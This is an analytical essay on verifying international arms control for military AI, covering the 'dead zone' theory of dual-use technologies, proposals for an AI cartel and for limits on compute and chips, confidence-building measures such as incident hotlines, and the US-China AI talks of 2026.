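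Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three cases that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they might reveal British weaknesses. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they seemed fairly harmless.

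In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, caused for example by a change of leader or social unrest, can also make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings may then hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, while states that had expected deception may take a chance on one with intensive verification.

### The dead zone

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains much of the difference with two variables. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have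 to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets by doing so when integration is high.

They applied these variables to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited monitoring |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

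States accept nuclear inspectors because a visit to a power station reveals little about their armed forces. Drones and cyber weapons are in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much about a state's other military capabilities. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the failure of the superpowers' attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons to this problem. Their theory isolates the effect of technology, so it does not rule out political causes.

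In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone as well. To check how a state uses a general-purpose model, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, training data and deployment plans. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an IAEA for AI.

They also expect AI to move other weapons into the dead zone. A warship without a crew doesn't need cabins or life-support equipment, so a navy could put missile launchers on an AI-steered cargo vessel that still looks much like any other. Software also makes conversion faster. An update might turn a company's crop-monitoring drones into military scouts within hours.

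How easy it is to tell a weapon from similar civilian technology depends partly on how states choose to deploy each. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they kept their missiles in hardened underground silos and launched their space rockets from pads above ground. They did this to protect the missiles and to lift heavier satellites, but it also made the two easy to tell apart.

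Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies deliberately create a similar difference by forming an "AI cartel". Members would put verifiable digital marks in their military AI systems, run them on distinct hardware or isolated networks, and require that people be able to trace the systems' decisions. The cartel would audit these systems and supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed its rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear technology, works in a similar way.

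Companies might join to keep their access to government customers. American chemical firms took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them about $600 million a year.

The cartel would make military AI easier to see, but it would not limit how much anyone had. Greater visibility could reduce suspicion and make limits possible later. However, a mark only identifies systems whose owners have marked them. A state could cheat by running an ordinary commercial model in a weapon and leaving the mark out, and inspectors would again have to search civilian systems to find it. Vaynman and Volpe leave the detailed rules to future research.

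They also state that members could tolerate some cheating if no member could keep a secret advantage for long and any such advantage were small. A slow accumulation of military uses fits these conditions well, but a compounding AI lead does not.

### Counting chips instead

Another approach is to limit compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Compute can be measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and most of it comes from specialised chips that few companies can make. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that limits on compute could be the basis for verifiable agreements on military AI. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that compute is more closely related to specific risks in military uses of AI than in AI generally. The paper says this hypothesis needs further research.

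*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections could help find undeclared large data centres. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, and install cameras to check that nobody moves or alters the chips.

Some of these methods have a direct precedent in START, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that states could set up similar monitoring of the chips entering and leaving data centres in less than two years. It is harder to estimate from outside which chips a data centre contains, because the same amount of electricity could power a few old chips or more new ones, and some may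 not be AI chips.

Inspectors would also want to know what the chips are doing. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a finished model can run on a small group of them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore let its monitoring body restrict how quickly chips communicate, so that they could run permitted models but not train forbidden ones. Inspectors could also get clues about the chips' activity from outside the building by measuring power use, heat and network traffic.

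Large computing clusters are much harder to hide than small ones. If each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.3 kilowatts, a cluster of 100,000 chips draws 130 megawatts, about as much as a small city. A cluster of 1,000 chips draws 1.3 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial district. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspections for hidden clusters will become less useful as developers get better at spreading training across many small sites. Whistleblowers and records that track each chip from the factory could still reveal hidden clusters.

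Even good records can miss enough chips for a large training run. If a country has a million AI chips and its records are accurate to within 1%, 10,000 chips could be unaccounted for. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they could carry out about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, roughly what analysts think the largest training runs of 2023 used. Whether hiding them would be militarily significant depends on the kind of advantage AI brings. An extra 1% of computing power would hardly matter in itself, but a secret training run of that size would matter a great deal if it could produce a capability that nobody else had.

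### What a chip count misses

Compute limits provide much less information about military use, because the same data centre can be used to plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, with only the data and instructions changed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state might use nominally civilian compute for military work, and that some high-risk military uses may not involve an easily detected facility. It adds that states may often be satisfied with their intelligence agencies' ability to find the important military sites.

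Adapting a finished model also takes far less compute than training one. If it took a thousandth as much, a model trained on 10,000 chips for three months could be adapted in the same time on ten chips, too few for a satellite to find. The software that guides a drone in its last seconds of flight can run on a small onboard processor. The hypothesis that compute tracks military risk therefore looks weak for most battlefield uses. It is more convincing for cyber operations that run thousands of AI agents at once, because each agent needs computing power for as long as it works.

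*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, which could check what the chip was doing and block forbidden uses. The paper suggests that such devices could show that a military had trained its models safely, or that the models were not capable enough to threaten others. More speculatively, a device inside a drone could confirm which limits its owner had programmed into it. The paper says it would be difficult to verify that the device is part of the drone's controls. The drone might have a second, ordinary chip that does the flying.

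A ceiling on compute would also shift competition to things it didn't limit, as the ceilings on battleships and silos did. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result each year, then after three years developers could get results under the same ceiling that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. Minuteman III similarly put more warheads into the same silos. States could lower the ceiling every year to compensate, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, which developers keep secret. They could also compete in data, training and the number of units that use AI, none of which can be measured by counting chips.

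Chip monitoring is therefore better suited to delaying the next generation of the most capable models than to limiting an army's many small improvements. The small improvements matter less, because a rival can counter most of them with its own. Faster AI research could produce a lead that a rival cannot counter, and for now that research depends on large, visible clusters.

### Promises that need few inspectors

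Some agreements are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidents without limiting quantities. These measures need little verification if neither side gains much by cheating, or if each side would immediately notice the other's violations.

An agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would be hard to verify, because no inspector could easily prove that a command system contained no software able to order a launch. But few leaders want a machine to make that decision, so they have little reason to cheat. Perry World House notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow machine control of launches, although they have not yet made formal commitments. It also argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for such agreements to be useful, even if the models change every few months.

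Governments can agree on the same words and still disagree about what they mean. One might require a commander to examine the evidence behind a warning, while another might let an officer approve a computer's recommendation in ten seconds. AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged the United States and China to define "meaningful human control" together. Jiang also wants both countries to rule out autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution similarly argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems or on strategically important infrastructure.

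An incidents agreement belongs in the second group. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep their distance, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. It needed no inspectors because the crew of the threatened ship could see every violation. The two navies met each year to review complaints, even when relations worsened in the early 1980s.

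Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It could set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet, or keep them out of certain areas. Observers don't need to know anything about a drone ship's software to see whether it keeps its distance. Such rules would work less well in cyberspace, where the victim of an intrusion may not know whose system carried it out or whether anyone ordered it.

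The military hotline Jiang proposes could help in a crisis by letting one government tell another that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. For example, a state might be willing to attack if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 50%. If an intrusion raised its estimate to 60% and a prompt call brought it back to 30%, the state would no longer attack. An attacker could make the same call to gain time, so the message would be more convincing if the intrusion stopped soon afterwards.

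A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which could take days. A hotline for incidents that unfold in minutes would need officers who are allowed to speak before their leaders have decided.

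### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took steps towards measures of this kind in the autumn of 2026. They had held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they held the first under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Trump and President Xi then met in Washington and agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

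In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the two governments described the outcome differently. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. China said that the countries "can continue" their dialogue on AI and that AI must remain under human control. Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they do not restrain AI development and include no verification or enforcement.

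In a speech on 10 November, summarised in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel, how serious an incident would have to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An unclear threshold is less of a problem for a warning than for a red line, since an unnecessary call does little harm.

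Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is much broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

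It is less clear that China sees this as an agreement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. It does say that the two sides will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how human control would work. The rule would also have little effect on most military AI, because a human already gives the order in systems such as Maven.

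Neither side has shown much interest in limits on AI itself. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. These restrictions are an attempt to limit China's compute without its consent, and they give China a reason to build its own chips, which outsiders would find harder to count.

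Who negotiates may also matter. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while several American agencies share responsibility for it. Yet the new dialogue began under a trade mechanism, with the Treasury secretary as its main American spokesman. Trade officials can keep the two sides talking, but a channel for military incidents will eventually need military officers from both countries. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
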